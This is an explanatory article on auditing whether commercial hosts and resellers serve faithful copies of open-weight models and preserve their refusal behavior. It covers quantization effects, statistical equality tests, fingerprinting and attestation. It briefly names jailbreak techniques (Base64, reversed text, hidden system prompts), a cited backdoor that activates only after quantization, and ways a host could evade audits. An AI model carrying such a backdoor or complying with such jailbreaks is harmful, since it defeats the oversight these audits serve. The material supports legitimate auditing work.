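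Those losses depended heavily on the quantization method. AWQ and GPTQ are common 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. The other rows show versions in GGUF, a format popular for running models on ordinary computers. The number after the Q is roughly the number of bits per weight.

| Method | Versions tested | Refusals fell sharply while quality held | Largest change in refusals, as scored by a language model |
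|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The last column's numbers are lower because it uses a different measure of refusal from the one behind the 68-point figure. By this measure, the Q3_K_S version's loss is below Kadadekar's 10-point threshold for a sharp fall. The losses with AWQ and GPTQ are very large on either measure. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama in the study, lost more than 60 points on the original refusal measure with both methods, even though its quality score rose.

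Kaya looked more closely at three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. One test gave each model 562 harmful requests and the first few words of a compliant answer, to see whether the model would continue the answer. The other used 400 jailbreak prompts and let the model begin its own answer. The table shows how many percentage points more often the 4-bit version complied than the original.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
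|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant opening supplied | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Of these changes, only Qwen2.5-3B's rise of 6.2 points and Llama's fall of 10.3 were statistically significant. Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks also rose 5.7 points, so its fall doesn't mean that quantization made it better at recognizing harm. When Kaya labeled a sample of the Qwen2.5-3B answers by hand, the estimated rise was 19.4 points, with a margin of error from 6 to 33.

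Individual answers are a poor guide to how quantization affects a model's safeguards. On Qwen2.5-3B, 68 of 562 requests got a harmful answer only from the 4-bit version and 33 only from the original, a net change of 35 requests, or 6.2%. Even with 8-bit versions, whose overall rates of harmful answers barely changed, 3% to 10% of requests switched between harmful and harmless answers. One different result in ten prompts tried on two hosts is therefore almost no evidence of a difference between the hosts.

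Kaya then asked whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Let $W$ stand for the original weights and $E$ for the error that rounding adds, so the 4-bit model's weights are $W + E$. Kaya built models with the weights

$$W + aE$$

and set $a$ to −1, ½, 1 and 2. At $a = -1$, the error has the same size but the opposite sign. Compliance changed almost in proportion to $a$, and the estimated effect reversed at −1, although neither reversal was significant on its own. Random errors of the same size moved the models both ways and averaged close to zero. The direction of each change therefore seems to come from the particular rounding error, not from a general tendency of the model to become more or less compliant when someone disturbs its weights.

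A standard quality check can miss a change in a model's safety behavior. With only half the rounding error, Llama complied with jailbreaks 5.8 percentage points less often, but the probability it assigned to a set of ordinary answers hardly changed.

The findings also help explain why audits disagree. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusals by 23 and 21 points. In Kaya's jailbreak test, the AWQ version of that model behaved about like the original, and the GPTQ version complied 5 points less often. The two researchers used different prompts and probably different copies with different rounding errors. If so, a customer can infer little about what a host's copy will refuse from a router's "4-bit" label, or even from the name of the method.

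Kaya recommends quantizing to 8 bits where memory allows, and testing every 4-bit version against its original. Using 8 bits doesn't guarantee that a model's behavior stays the same, as Perplexity found when its quantized R1 1776 began refusing political questions again. Kaya also cites research showing that someone can deliberately prepare a model to behave well at full precision and misbehave once another company quantizes it. A host that gets its weights from an unknown modifier therefore can't rely on tests of the full-precision version.

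## How far do hosted versions differ from the originals in tests?

In the quantization studies, researchers compared copies they had made themselves. Testing a commercial endpoint is harder because the tester sees only the returned text and has to infer from it whether the host is running the model it advertises. Tests since 2024 have often found measurable differences between hosted versions and the originals, but very few measured refusals.

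### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats comparing a hosted model with the original as a two-sample problem, a standard problem in statistics. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the reference weights and the endpoint, then checks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same distribution. One answer from each isn't enough, because a model picks its tokens at random and its wording varies from one answer to the next.

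The test needs a way to score how similar two answers are, known as a kernel. Gao and colleagues use one based on the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two texts differ. Their kernel counts the positions at which the texts agree:

$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Here $y_i$ is the token at position $i$ of the answer $y$, $L$ is the maximum length, and the term in the sum is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't. Let $P$ be the distribution of answers from the reference weights and $Q$ the distribution from the endpoint. For a given prompt, the distance between them, called the Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD), is

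$$\text{MMD}(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim P}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim Q}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y, y')].$$

This distance is the average similarity between two reference answers, plus the average similarity between two endpoint answers, minus twice the average similarity between a reference answer and an endpoint answer. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, all three averages are equal and the distance is zero. The test averages this distance over all the prompts.

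Suppose a tester sends a risky request to the reference weights three times and gets "I can't help", "I can't help" and "I won't help". Counting each word as one token, the three possible pairs have 3, 2 and 2 matches, an average of 2.33. Three hosts respond to the same request as follows:

| Host | Its three answers | Average matches among its own answers | Average matches with the reference answers | Estimated distance |
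|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "I can't help", "I won't help", "I can't help" | 2.33 | 2.56 | −0.44 |
| B | "Sorry, not possible", "Sorry, not possible", "Sorry, not allowed" | 2.33 | 0 | 4.67 |
| C | "Sure, start here", "Sure, start here", "Sure, start now" | 2.33 | 0 | 4.67 |

Host A gives the same answers as the reference weights in a different order. Its estimated distance from the reference is slightly below zero. The true distance can't be negative, but an estimate from three answers is rough. Hosts B and C are equally far from the reference, although B always refuses and C always complies, because the kernel counts matching tokens regardless of their meaning.

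The tester then has to rule out chance. One method is to pool the six answers, split them at random into two groups of three, and see how often the new distance is at least as large as the real one. There are only 20 such splits, and for host B two of them give 4.67: the real split and the same split with the groups swapped. That is 10%, so with three answers per group to one prompt, this test can't meet the usual 5% standard, however different the answers are.

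Gao and colleagues used many more answers, about ten for each of 25 prompts. They quantized or watermarked models themselves, and the test detected these changes with a median probability of 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a text's source.) The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the prompts came from Wikipedia.

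### The 2024 audit of Llama hosts

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints run by nine hosts, covering four of Meta's Llama models. The prompts asked each model to continue passages from Wikipedia. The two smaller models also received prompts that asked for code or gave ordinary instructions. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed both from those produced by Meta's weights at full precision and from those produced by the same weights at 16 bits, so no host failed just for using the standard 16-bit format.

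Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity failed on all four models, Amazon's Bedrock on three, Groq on two, and Fireworks and Replicate on one each. Azure, DeepInfra, Together AI and Anyscale had no failures. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. The company did not see the results before publication.

Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. One prompt asked for the continuation of a passage about a book of interviews. In the samples that the paper prints, the made-up details changed each time with Meta's weights, while Perplexity's endpoint always gave the publisher as St. Martin's Press and the year as 1988. This doesn't mean that Perplexity had swapped the model, because a lower temperature than the 1 that the researchers requested could also make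 answers this repetitive.

Only two of the nine hosts had disclosed changes that would affect the distribution of answers. Fireworks reused stored answers to similar requests, and Together quantized some models. The hosts have since switched to newer models and software, so these results, which are more than two years old, are a poor guide to which host matches the original models most closely today.

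### Why a different distribution need not be less safe

Changing the temperature can make a model more or less likely to refuse. If a model usually refuses a request, halving the temperature makes it refuse more often. But if it refuses only 30% of the time at a temperature of 1 and complies otherwise, the same change cuts the refusal rate to about 16%. An equality test could flag the endpoint in both cases.

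Even for coding, where Gao and colleagues could score the answers automatically, the distance between two endpoints only moderately predicted the difference in their accuracy, explaining about 39% of the variation.

An endpoint can also pass the test and still respond differently to dangerous requests. Wikipedia passages and coding exercises would rarely trigger a safety filter, so a host could pass with strict filters or none. The test can also miss changes to the weights. Many hosts return plain text without the individual tokens, so the audit had to compare characters, which made quantization and watermarking harder to detect. The audit didn't test retraining that removes a model's refusals, but such retraining might well show up, since training on code changed how a model continued Wikipedia passages.

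### More recent tests of ordinary hosts

In AI Ping's measurements from the last quarter of 2025, Li and colleagues found that most hosts' list prices for popular models were close to the developer's own, but speed varied much more. About a million DeepSeek-V3.2 requests spread across several hosts ran at an average speed about 90% higher than on DeepSeek's own service. Some hosts responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of requests and others to almost 5%. Hosts also differed in how much text they accepted and which request formats they supported. Several models became faster in the weeks after hosts first listed them.

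The study didn't test safety, though a shorter context limit could affect it if a router cuts a safety instruction out of a long conversation to fit. Inconsistent error messages also make refusals harder to measure. Some hosts sent an empty response with a success code, or put an error message inside a response marked as successful. A tester can't tell whether an empty response comes from a filter or a crash.

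Tencent researchers have since found differences at several large hosts of a DeepSeek model. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared six other hosts' answers to 12 fixed prompts with the probabilities reported by DeepSeek's own API. On its measure of average difference, where zero means none, fresh answers from DeepSeek's API scored −0.0007. The other hosts scored from about 0.12 at DeepInfra to 0.57 at Alibaba's cloud, and all differed by more than chance could explain. Tencent also sells cloud services, so it competes with some of the hosts it tested.

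The result doesn't identify the cause, which could be different software, lower precision or another version of the model. It also isn't evidence that hosts have become less faithful since 2024, because the two audits used different models and tests.

Larger differences from the original model were not associated with lower accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions. DigitalOcean's endpoint, which deviated most on long passages, completed 82.6% of the tasks in the quarter of a benchmark's computer tasks that required the least output, and 13.6% in the quarter that required the most. Tasks that need more output are usually harder, so most of that decline may be unrelated to the host. Wu and colleagues did not test refusals or jailbreaks.

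### Unofficial resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, did measure jailbreaks, but on what they call shadow APIs. These very different services resell access to models such as GPT-5, often to people in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. They use, or claim to use, their own accounts with the developer, and they don't disclose where they send requests. The definition excludes OpenRouter and documented cloud services such as Azure. The researchers found 17 of these resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers, 15 of them run by individuals with no transparent identity.

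Between September and December 2025, the researchers audited three resellers, labeled A, E and H. They tested eight models at each, or 24 endpoints in total. Six of the models were closed models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two were DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

The researchers used LLMmap to identify the model behind each endpoint. This fingerprinting program sends a model a set of questions and finds the closest match among profiles of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Reseller H's GPT-4o-mini, for example, most closely matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The 11 included four of the six DeepSeek endpoints, of which three matched a different DeepSeek version or mode and one matched a small Gemma model from Google. Another three endpoints matched the advertised model, but only loosely.

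LLMmap was right 96% of the time on endpoints that the researchers had set up themselves. Model Equality Testing was right 88% of the time and missed about 19% of substitutions. The fingerprints are therefore fairly strong evidence that something was wrong at many of these endpoints, but weaker evidence of which models they were running. For example, GPT-5 from resellers A and E looked like GLM-4-9B, yet it scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a competition math test. A model with 9 billion parameters should do far worse, so both resellers were probably running something other than GLM-4-9B.

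For the safety test, the researchers put 150 harmful requests from two standard sets to one model from each developer, using four jailbreaks. GPT-4o-mini then scored how harmful each answer was. The largest contrasts that the paper describes are these:

| Model | Jailbreak | Request set | Official API | Resellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Request encoded in Base64 | JailbreakBench | 0.02 | 0.04 (A) |
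| GPT-5-mini | Request encoded in Base64 | AdvBench | 0.01 | 0.05 (A) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Characters reversed | JailbreakBench | 0.90 | 0.67 to 0.68 (all three) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Characters reversed | AdvBench | 0.95 | About 0.82 (all three) |

The increases for GPT-5-mini are small, since even a fivefold rise brings the score only to 0.05, close to the bottom of the scale. The drops for Gemini are larger, but they may reflect a less capable model rather than stronger refusals. The resellers' Gemini-2.5-flash answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had turned off or cut back the model's reasoning. A model that has trouble reading a reversed request will also have trouble answering it, so it could look safer.

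The differences for DeepSeek-Chat were smaller and also went in both directions. Answers from resellers A and H were more harmful than the official API's under a jailbreak that combines several techniques, and less harmful when the characters were reversed. But Model Equality Testing found significant differences in 10 of 12 comparisons with the official API, including four of the six that used harmful requests. This is some of the best evidence that an endpoint can fail an equality test while its responses to harmful requests change fairly little.

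We can't infer much about ordinary hosts from these results. A reseller of GPT-5 can't download the model, so it has to pay the developer for every request or substitute something cheaper. A host of an open-weight model can get the real weights without paying per request, though it can still save money by quantizing them or serving a smaller model. Across the 24 endpoints, price didn't predict how much accuracy the reseller's version lost, so customers couldn't protect themselves by paying more.

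### One Gemma model on two servers

The closest thing to a direct comparison of refusals at a mainstream host is a side experiment in *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which found that some models refuse many more harmless requests when the user attaches a blank image. To check whether commercial hosting caused this, the researchers ran Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-12B both on Amazon's Bedrock and on their own machines with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. They added no filters in either place.

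They sent both copies the same 100 requests, which sound harmful but aren't, and repeated the test with three different images attached.

| Attached to the request | Refused on Bedrock | Refused on the researchers' server | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% | 5% | −2.5 to +5.1 |
| Large blank image | 13% | 12% | −2.2 to +4.5 |
| Small blank image | 13% | 12% | −2.2 to +4.5 |
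| Image of a caption | 6% | 9% | −8.0 to +1.0 |

All four intervals are within 10 percentage points of zero, the margin the researchers used for calling the two versions equivalent. The blank images also raised refusals by 7 points in both versions. The two copies had the same weights and no added filters, so Amazon's serving software doesn't seem to have changed this model's refusals much.

Ten points is a wide margin for a model that refuses only about 5% of these requests, because its refusal rate could double and the change would still be well within the margin. All the requests were harmless, so the experiment doesn't show whether Bedrock's copy is equally likely to refuse a request for malware or a weapon. The 100 requests also came from the start of a file sorted by topic, so they covered only deception and harassment.

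The researchers wanted to run the comparison on Qwen3-VL-8B, whose refusals rise by about 30 points when a blank image is attached, but Bedrock offered only the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, which was too large for their own machines. The result covers one model at one host, and a host that quantizes more heavily or adds its own system prompt might do worse.

### The comparison nobody seems to have made

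No paper on arXiv, where most AI research first comes out, seems to compare refusals or jailbreaks for one open-weight model across several mainstream hosts. A company or news outlet may have published such a test. The other evidence on refusals comes from tests that each cover one host, such as those of Perplexity's quantized R1 1776 and of DeepSeek R1 on Azure.

A researcher could fill this gap with fairly ordinary methods. The baseline would be a downloaded copy of the reference weights, run on the researcher's own machines with the developer's recommended chat template and settings. Running the baseline twice would show how much results vary when nothing has changed. Testing 8-bit and 4-bit copies would help show how much of any difference from the baseline quantization could explain, although a host's 4-bit copy may have different rounding errors.

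The same prompts would then go to each host, either directly or through a router with fallbacks turned off. The prompts should include openly harmful requests, known jailbreaks, harmless requests that sound harmful, and political questions in English and Chinese. The system prompt, temperature and reasoning mode would have to be the same for every host.

Each prompt would need several attempts, because a model doesn't always make the same decision about the same request. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters under different random seeds and temperatures, and classed 6.7% to 12.0% of the prompts as highly unstable. Ten attempts per request, the number Timm and colleagues used when testing closed models, would be reasonable here too.

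The test would also need enough different prompts. Suppose the true refusal rate is $p_1$ for the reference weights and $p_2$ at a host. With one attempt per prompt and separate prompts for the two, a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

prompts for each. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% takes about 680. Sending both the same prompts, as the Gemma experiment did, usually reduces this number, because differences in difficulty between prompts then cancel out. A researcher comparing ten hosts would need more, since ten comparisons give chance more opportunities to produce a false alarm.

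Tests should count filter blocks separately from the model's own refusals. Suppose one host's filter blocks 20% of harmful requests and its model refuses half of the rest, while a second host has no filter and its model refuses 60%. Both hosts answer 40% of the harmful requests. If a deployer turns off the first host's filter, and the model also refuses half of the requests the filter had blocked, that host will answer 50%.

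Error codes often make it possible to tell a block by the host's filter from a refusal by the model. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) looked for codes such as DeepSeek's "Content Exists Risk" and stock phrases such as "I can't comply with". It also found an OpenAI error for blocked prompts that OpenAI's documentation didn't list. A researcher should therefore keep every raw response, including blank ones, and put unclear cases in a separate category. Where a host lets customers turn its filters off, running the prompts with the filters on and off would give a clearer answer.

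Comparing hosted versions with the originals would require scoring all the answers with the same judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the results in several ways. Attacks written in less widely used languages seemed to succeed 96.0% of the time when a program searched the answers for keywords, but only 2.7% when a language model graded them. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two other attacks. If two hosts each measured jailbreak rates in their own way, those rates would therefore be almost useless for comparing the hosts.

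The researcher would then have to repeat the whole test over several months. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, both closed models, and retested them 11 to 18 days later. Between the two rounds, seven of 35 combinations of reseller and model gained or lost a flag for answering differently from the official API. Four resellers returned requests to use outside tools in the first round, even though the instructions had disabled those tools, and none did in the second. Mainstream hosts may be more stable than resellers, but they also change their software and filters.

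A host might close the researcher's account partway through, because the test would look like an attempt to misuse the model. The researcher should report that as a result too, since banning accounts is one of the safeguards a host can add.

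## How can a customer check what a host is serving?

Few customers can run a months-long comparison of many hosts, but they may still want to know whether their host is running the model it advertises and whether anything has changed since they last tested it. Usually their only evidence is the answers the host returns.

Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models typically name only their family and developer. Questions about size or precision got reliable answers less than 5% of the time. A host can also change the reply by adding one line to the system prompt, such as "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI". This often worked on Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models.

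Statistical comparison with a trusted copy works better and can be very cheap. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask an endpoint 250 times to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colors, because models differ in which options they pick most often. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents on the four models they priced, and the method usually detected when one of 16 models had been completely replaced by another. But for some models, even minor configuration changes made an endpoint fail the audit while it was serving the right model. Neither this method nor any other test that uses only answers can prove whether a hidden prompt, a different model or something else caused a failure.

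### The Rank-Based Uniformity Test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to test open-weight models with ordinary prompts. For each prompt, the tester gets one answer from the host and 100 from the reference weights, run locally, then checks where the host's answer falls among the 100.

To compare answers, the test gives each one a score. At every position in an answer, the reference model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The test takes the logarithm of the rank of the token that actually appears, then averages over the answer. An answer made up entirely of the model's first choices scores 0, and more surprising wording scores higher. If $s_i$ is the score of the host's answer to prompt $i$, and $s_{ij}$ is the score of the $j$-th reference answer, the host's position is

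$$r_i = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100} \mathbf{1}\{s_i > s_{ij}\},$$

with ties broken at random. An answer that scores above 80 of the 100 reference answers has $r_i = 0.8$. If the host runs the same model with the same settings, $r_i$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over $n$ prompts, the test measures how unevenly the positions are spread:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - \frac{i - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

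Here $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest position, and $(i - 0.5)/n$ is where it would be if the positions were evenly spaced. If $D$ is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the tester concludes that the endpoint differs from the reference.

Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts per test, from real conversations with ChatGPT. They simulated a host that sends some share of its requests to an altered model, and scored each test by its chance of detecting this, averaged over all shares from 0 to 100%. A score near 0.05 is no better than the false alarm rate. Even a very good test scores below 1, because no test can reliably detect the altered model when it receives only a tiny share of requests.

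| Hidden change | Rank-Based Uniformity Test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| The same three models at 8 bits | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hidden jailbreak in the system prompt | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on 500 examples, either harmless instructions or harmful questions and answers, the test also detected the change within the first pass through the data. When they replaced one model with a completely different one, the test again did better than the alternatives.

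The weak results at 8 bits matter for safety because a test on everyday chat could miss changes like the one in Perplexity's R1 1776, which began refusing political questions again after quantization to 8 bits. The hidden jailbreaks were also easy to detect because they instructed the model to adopt a new personality. A system prompt to avoid one subject would leave most ordinary answers nearly unchanged. The test would detect a new filter only if some of its prompts triggered it.

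On real hosts, the test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96% of trials at Nebius and 99% at Novita, but it flagged Gemma-2-9B at Nebius in only 31%. It flagged Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service in 19% of trials, while Model Equality Testing flagged it in every trial. Model Equality Testing's rate fell to 21% once the researchers restored a space that the service was leaving out at the start of each answer, so a failed test can reflect a trivial formatting difference.

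### IRIS, for routers that replace only some requests

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, an audit designed for services that swap the model on only a fraction of requests. It prompts the service for short random strings, such as 16 random bits. Language models are bad at producing random strings, and their biases differ from model to model. A classifier trained on strings from known models estimates the probability that a string came from the advertised model. If that probability is low enough, the string counts as a "tell".

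Suppose the service sends a fraction $\varepsilon$ of requests to a substitute, and each answer from the substitute is a tell with probability $q$. A single query then produces a tell with probability at least $\varepsilon q$. The chance that $m$ independent queries produce none is at most $(1-\varepsilon q)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon q m}$. To keep the chance of missing the substitute at or below $\delta$, the auditor needs

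$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

queries, rounded up. When the researchers served a 4-bit version of the small model Qwen3-0.6B in place of the 16-bit one, $q$ was 0.42. If the service does this to a tenth of requests ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing it ($\delta = 0.05$),

$$m = \frac{\ln 20}{0.1 \times 0.42} = \frac{2.996}{0.042} \approx 71.3,$$

so about 72 queries are enough. The estimate of $q$ is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.52, so the real number could be anywhere from 58 to 111. If the service replaced only a twentieth of requests, the number would double.

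The formula doesn't account for false alarms. When the researchers compared two honest 16-bit runs, up to 3% of answers still counted as tells. At that rate, an auditor who sent 72 queries and treated any tell as proof would wrongly accuse 89% of honest hosts. To keep false alarms below 5% over 72 queries, the auditor needs a threshold that fewer than one in 1,400 honest answers would cross. Setting that threshold would first require well over 3,000 answers from a trusted copy.

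In a larger trial, Zhang and colleagues instead counted the tells among 80 answers and compared the count with the rate expected from an honest host. They mixed real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter. When 30% of answers came from a substitute, the audit detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. When 10% came from a substitute, the audit detected it only 30% of the time. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models because the audit couldn't tell their random strings apart well enough.

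An auditor should also spread the queries over many conversations. In a simulation where the router sent runs of about 16 consecutive requests to the same model, detection fell from 100% to 77%. OpenRouter normally sends all the messages in a conversation to one host, so queries sent in a single conversation could all reach the same model.

IRIS provides very little evidence about safety behavior. A request for random bits wouldn't trigger a safety filter, and IRIS didn't test hidden system prompts or models retrained to remove refusals.

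### How a host can evade these tests

Cai and colleagues studied what a dishonest host could do. It could use a substitute model for only some of its answers. On large Llama models, Model Equality Testing did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version. The host could also make a change too small for the test to detect. Classifiers trained to tell the text of 8-bit versions from that of the originals were right about half the time, the same as guessing, and the two versions' benchmark scores were close.

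A host could also recognize the test. Benchmarks and standard jailbreak sets are public, so a host could send those prompts to the genuine model, or apply a strict filter only to them, and handle all other requests differently. IRIS has this weakness because requests for random bits are unusual. A simple classifier detected all 13 obvious requests that Zhang and colleagues tried, and three of four disguised ones. They made the strings harder to spot by asking for them inside a line of an imaginary device log, but a router that classifies requests by purpose could still detect the test. Zhu and colleagues used prompts that are harder to recognize because they look like normal traffic, but didn't test a host that knew their method.

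Finally, a host can withhold information that would help customers check the model. Some hosts return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token. Small changes to a model are far easier to detect from these than from text. According to Cai and colleagues, Amazon's Bedrock and Nebius did not return them in March 2025.

Differences between honest hosts also make cheating harder to prove. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of two models, always choosing the most likely token, and the outputs never matched exactly. They attributed this to differences in hardware and software. A host accused of swapping models could give the same explanation, often truthfully. For an established host, accidental or unannounced changes are probably a bigger concern than deliberate evasion, and the tests are much better at catching such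 changes.

### Hardware attestation

A host can offer stronger evidence by running the model in a Trusted Execution Environment, as Tinfoil does for Duck.ai. When the service starts, the hardware records and signs a cryptographic hash of the software and weights it has loaded. A hash is a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The customer compares this hash with that of the developer's published weights. A quantized or retrained copy has a different hash, and the host can't hide the difference by recognizing test prompts.

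This protection slows the model moderately. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 chip with 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced about 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to begin an answer than the unprotected version. Adoption is the larger obstacle. The host has to install suitable hardware and open its serving software to inspection, and someone has to publish trustworthy hashes. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

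Attestation can prove which weights ran, but not that they are safe. The hash of a model with its refusals removed is as valid as the hash of the original. A match with DeepSeek's published R1 would confirm that the host hasn't retrained the model, so the political censorship in the weights would still be there. Attestation covers system prompts and filters only if the host includes them in the signed record. That record normally wouldn't include a filter at the router or text that the deployer adds to each request.

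### "Referential security"

Suppose a customer reads that a certain model refuses 95% of requests for malware. To use that result, the customer has to know which system it describes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) argues that the model's name usually isn't enough to identify that system.

A security warning for ordinary software names an exact version, and anyone can check whether they have it. A hosted model's name refers to a combination of weights, system prompts, filters, sampling settings, software and hardware that can change from one request to the next. Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim "bound" if its identifier refers to the same configuration wherever and whenever people mean to rely on the claim. They call any other safety claim "unbound". Such a claim may have been true of the tested system, but nobody can tell whether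 it applies to the system they are using.

The researchers' evidence comes from OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI attached a code to each answer, which was supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. Over two months in 2026, the researchers sent the same prompt with the same settings to six model names, 11,600 times each. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and the most common code never accounted for more than 19% of the answers. The codes kept changing even for model names that included a fixed date.

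This shows that the codes are a poor identifier, but not that the models behaved differently. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the codes mean, and many of the changes may have been routine hardware or software updates. The definition of a stable name allows for such updates by counting only "materially different" configurations. But a customer can learn whether a difference is material to refusals only by testing refusals. A sensible compromise is for anyone who publishes a safety result to state the host, date, precision, system prompt and filter settings along with the model's name.

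Ristea and Mavroudis also say that a stable reference is necessary but not sufficient. A customer could know exactly which configuration a host runs and still find that it helps with malware.

### Checks that are available now

Developers can test other companies' copies of their models, as Moonshot AI does. It released the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside Kimi K2.6 after users complained that K2 Thinking scored worse than expected on benchmarks. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of those complaints to wrong sampling settings, but also reports widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and other hosts.

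The tool has six parts. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, the first checks that a host enforces the required settings by sending requests that the host should reject, such as ones with the wrong temperature. The other five test the model on reading text in images, answering questions about images, solving competition math problems, calling outside tools, and programming. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

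None of the six parts measures refusals, filters or political answers. A host could remove the model's refusals and still pass, as long as the model remained good at math and programming. The settings check has some indirect value for safety, since temperature affects how often a model refuses. Moonshot could add a safety test fairly easily, because it has the original model to compare with. It also sells its own hosted service, so it competes with the companies it grades. But hosts can check most of its results, because it has published every test except the programming one. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how the earlier version of the tool helped debug Kimi K2's tool calls in vLLM.

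A router's listings show which hosts offer a model and at what advertised precision, but that label doesn't fully show what a host is serving. Zhang and colleagues compared hosts of three open-weight models on OpenRouter and could tell them apart in 14 of 15 pairs. Two hosts of Mistral NeMo advertised the same 8-bit format, yet a classifier could distinguish their random strings almost perfectly.

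Pinning requests to one host stops the router from switching hosts between requests. On OpenRouter, a customer can do this by naming a single host in the "only" field. Putting the host first in the "order" field works only if the customer also turns off fallbacks, because OpenRouter may otherwise use another host when the first one fails. Pinned requests fail when the chosen host is down, and that host can still change its own setup.

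The table shows how each check would respond to three changes that could affect safety. Where nobody has tested a check against a change, the entry is inferred from how the check works.

| Check | New system prompt | New filter | Retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model what it is | No | No | Rarely |
| Short lists of choices (Miao and colleagues) | Sometimes | Very unlikely | Possibly |
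| Rank-Based Uniformity Test | Yes, if it changes ordinary answers | Only if ordinary prompts trigger it | Usually |
| IRIS | Possibly | Very unlikely | Possibly |
| Hardware attestation | Only if the signed record includes it | Only if the signed record includes it | Yes |
| Kimi Vendor Verifier | Only if it hurts performance | Very unlikely | Only if it hurts performance |
| Router's host and precision labels | No | No | No |
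| Pinning to one host | No | No | No |
| Rerunning a safety test | Yes, if it changes tested answers | Yes, if it blocks tested prompts | Yes, if they change tested answers |

Rerunning a safety test is the only one of these checks that measures safety behavior directly. The customer should send the prompts through the finished product, with its own system prompt and filters in place, and include harmless requests to catch new overblocking. Keeping some prompts private and replacing them over time also helps. If a host does well on public prompts and badly on private ones, it may have adapted to the public set.

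A small test can catch a serious failure. With about 60 prompts per round, a customer has an 80% chance of noticing that refusals have fallen from 90% to 70%. Having the same chance of noticing a fall to 85% takes about 680 prompts per round. A homework company could run the smaller test every week and the larger one whenever it changes hosts, model versions or its own system prompt.

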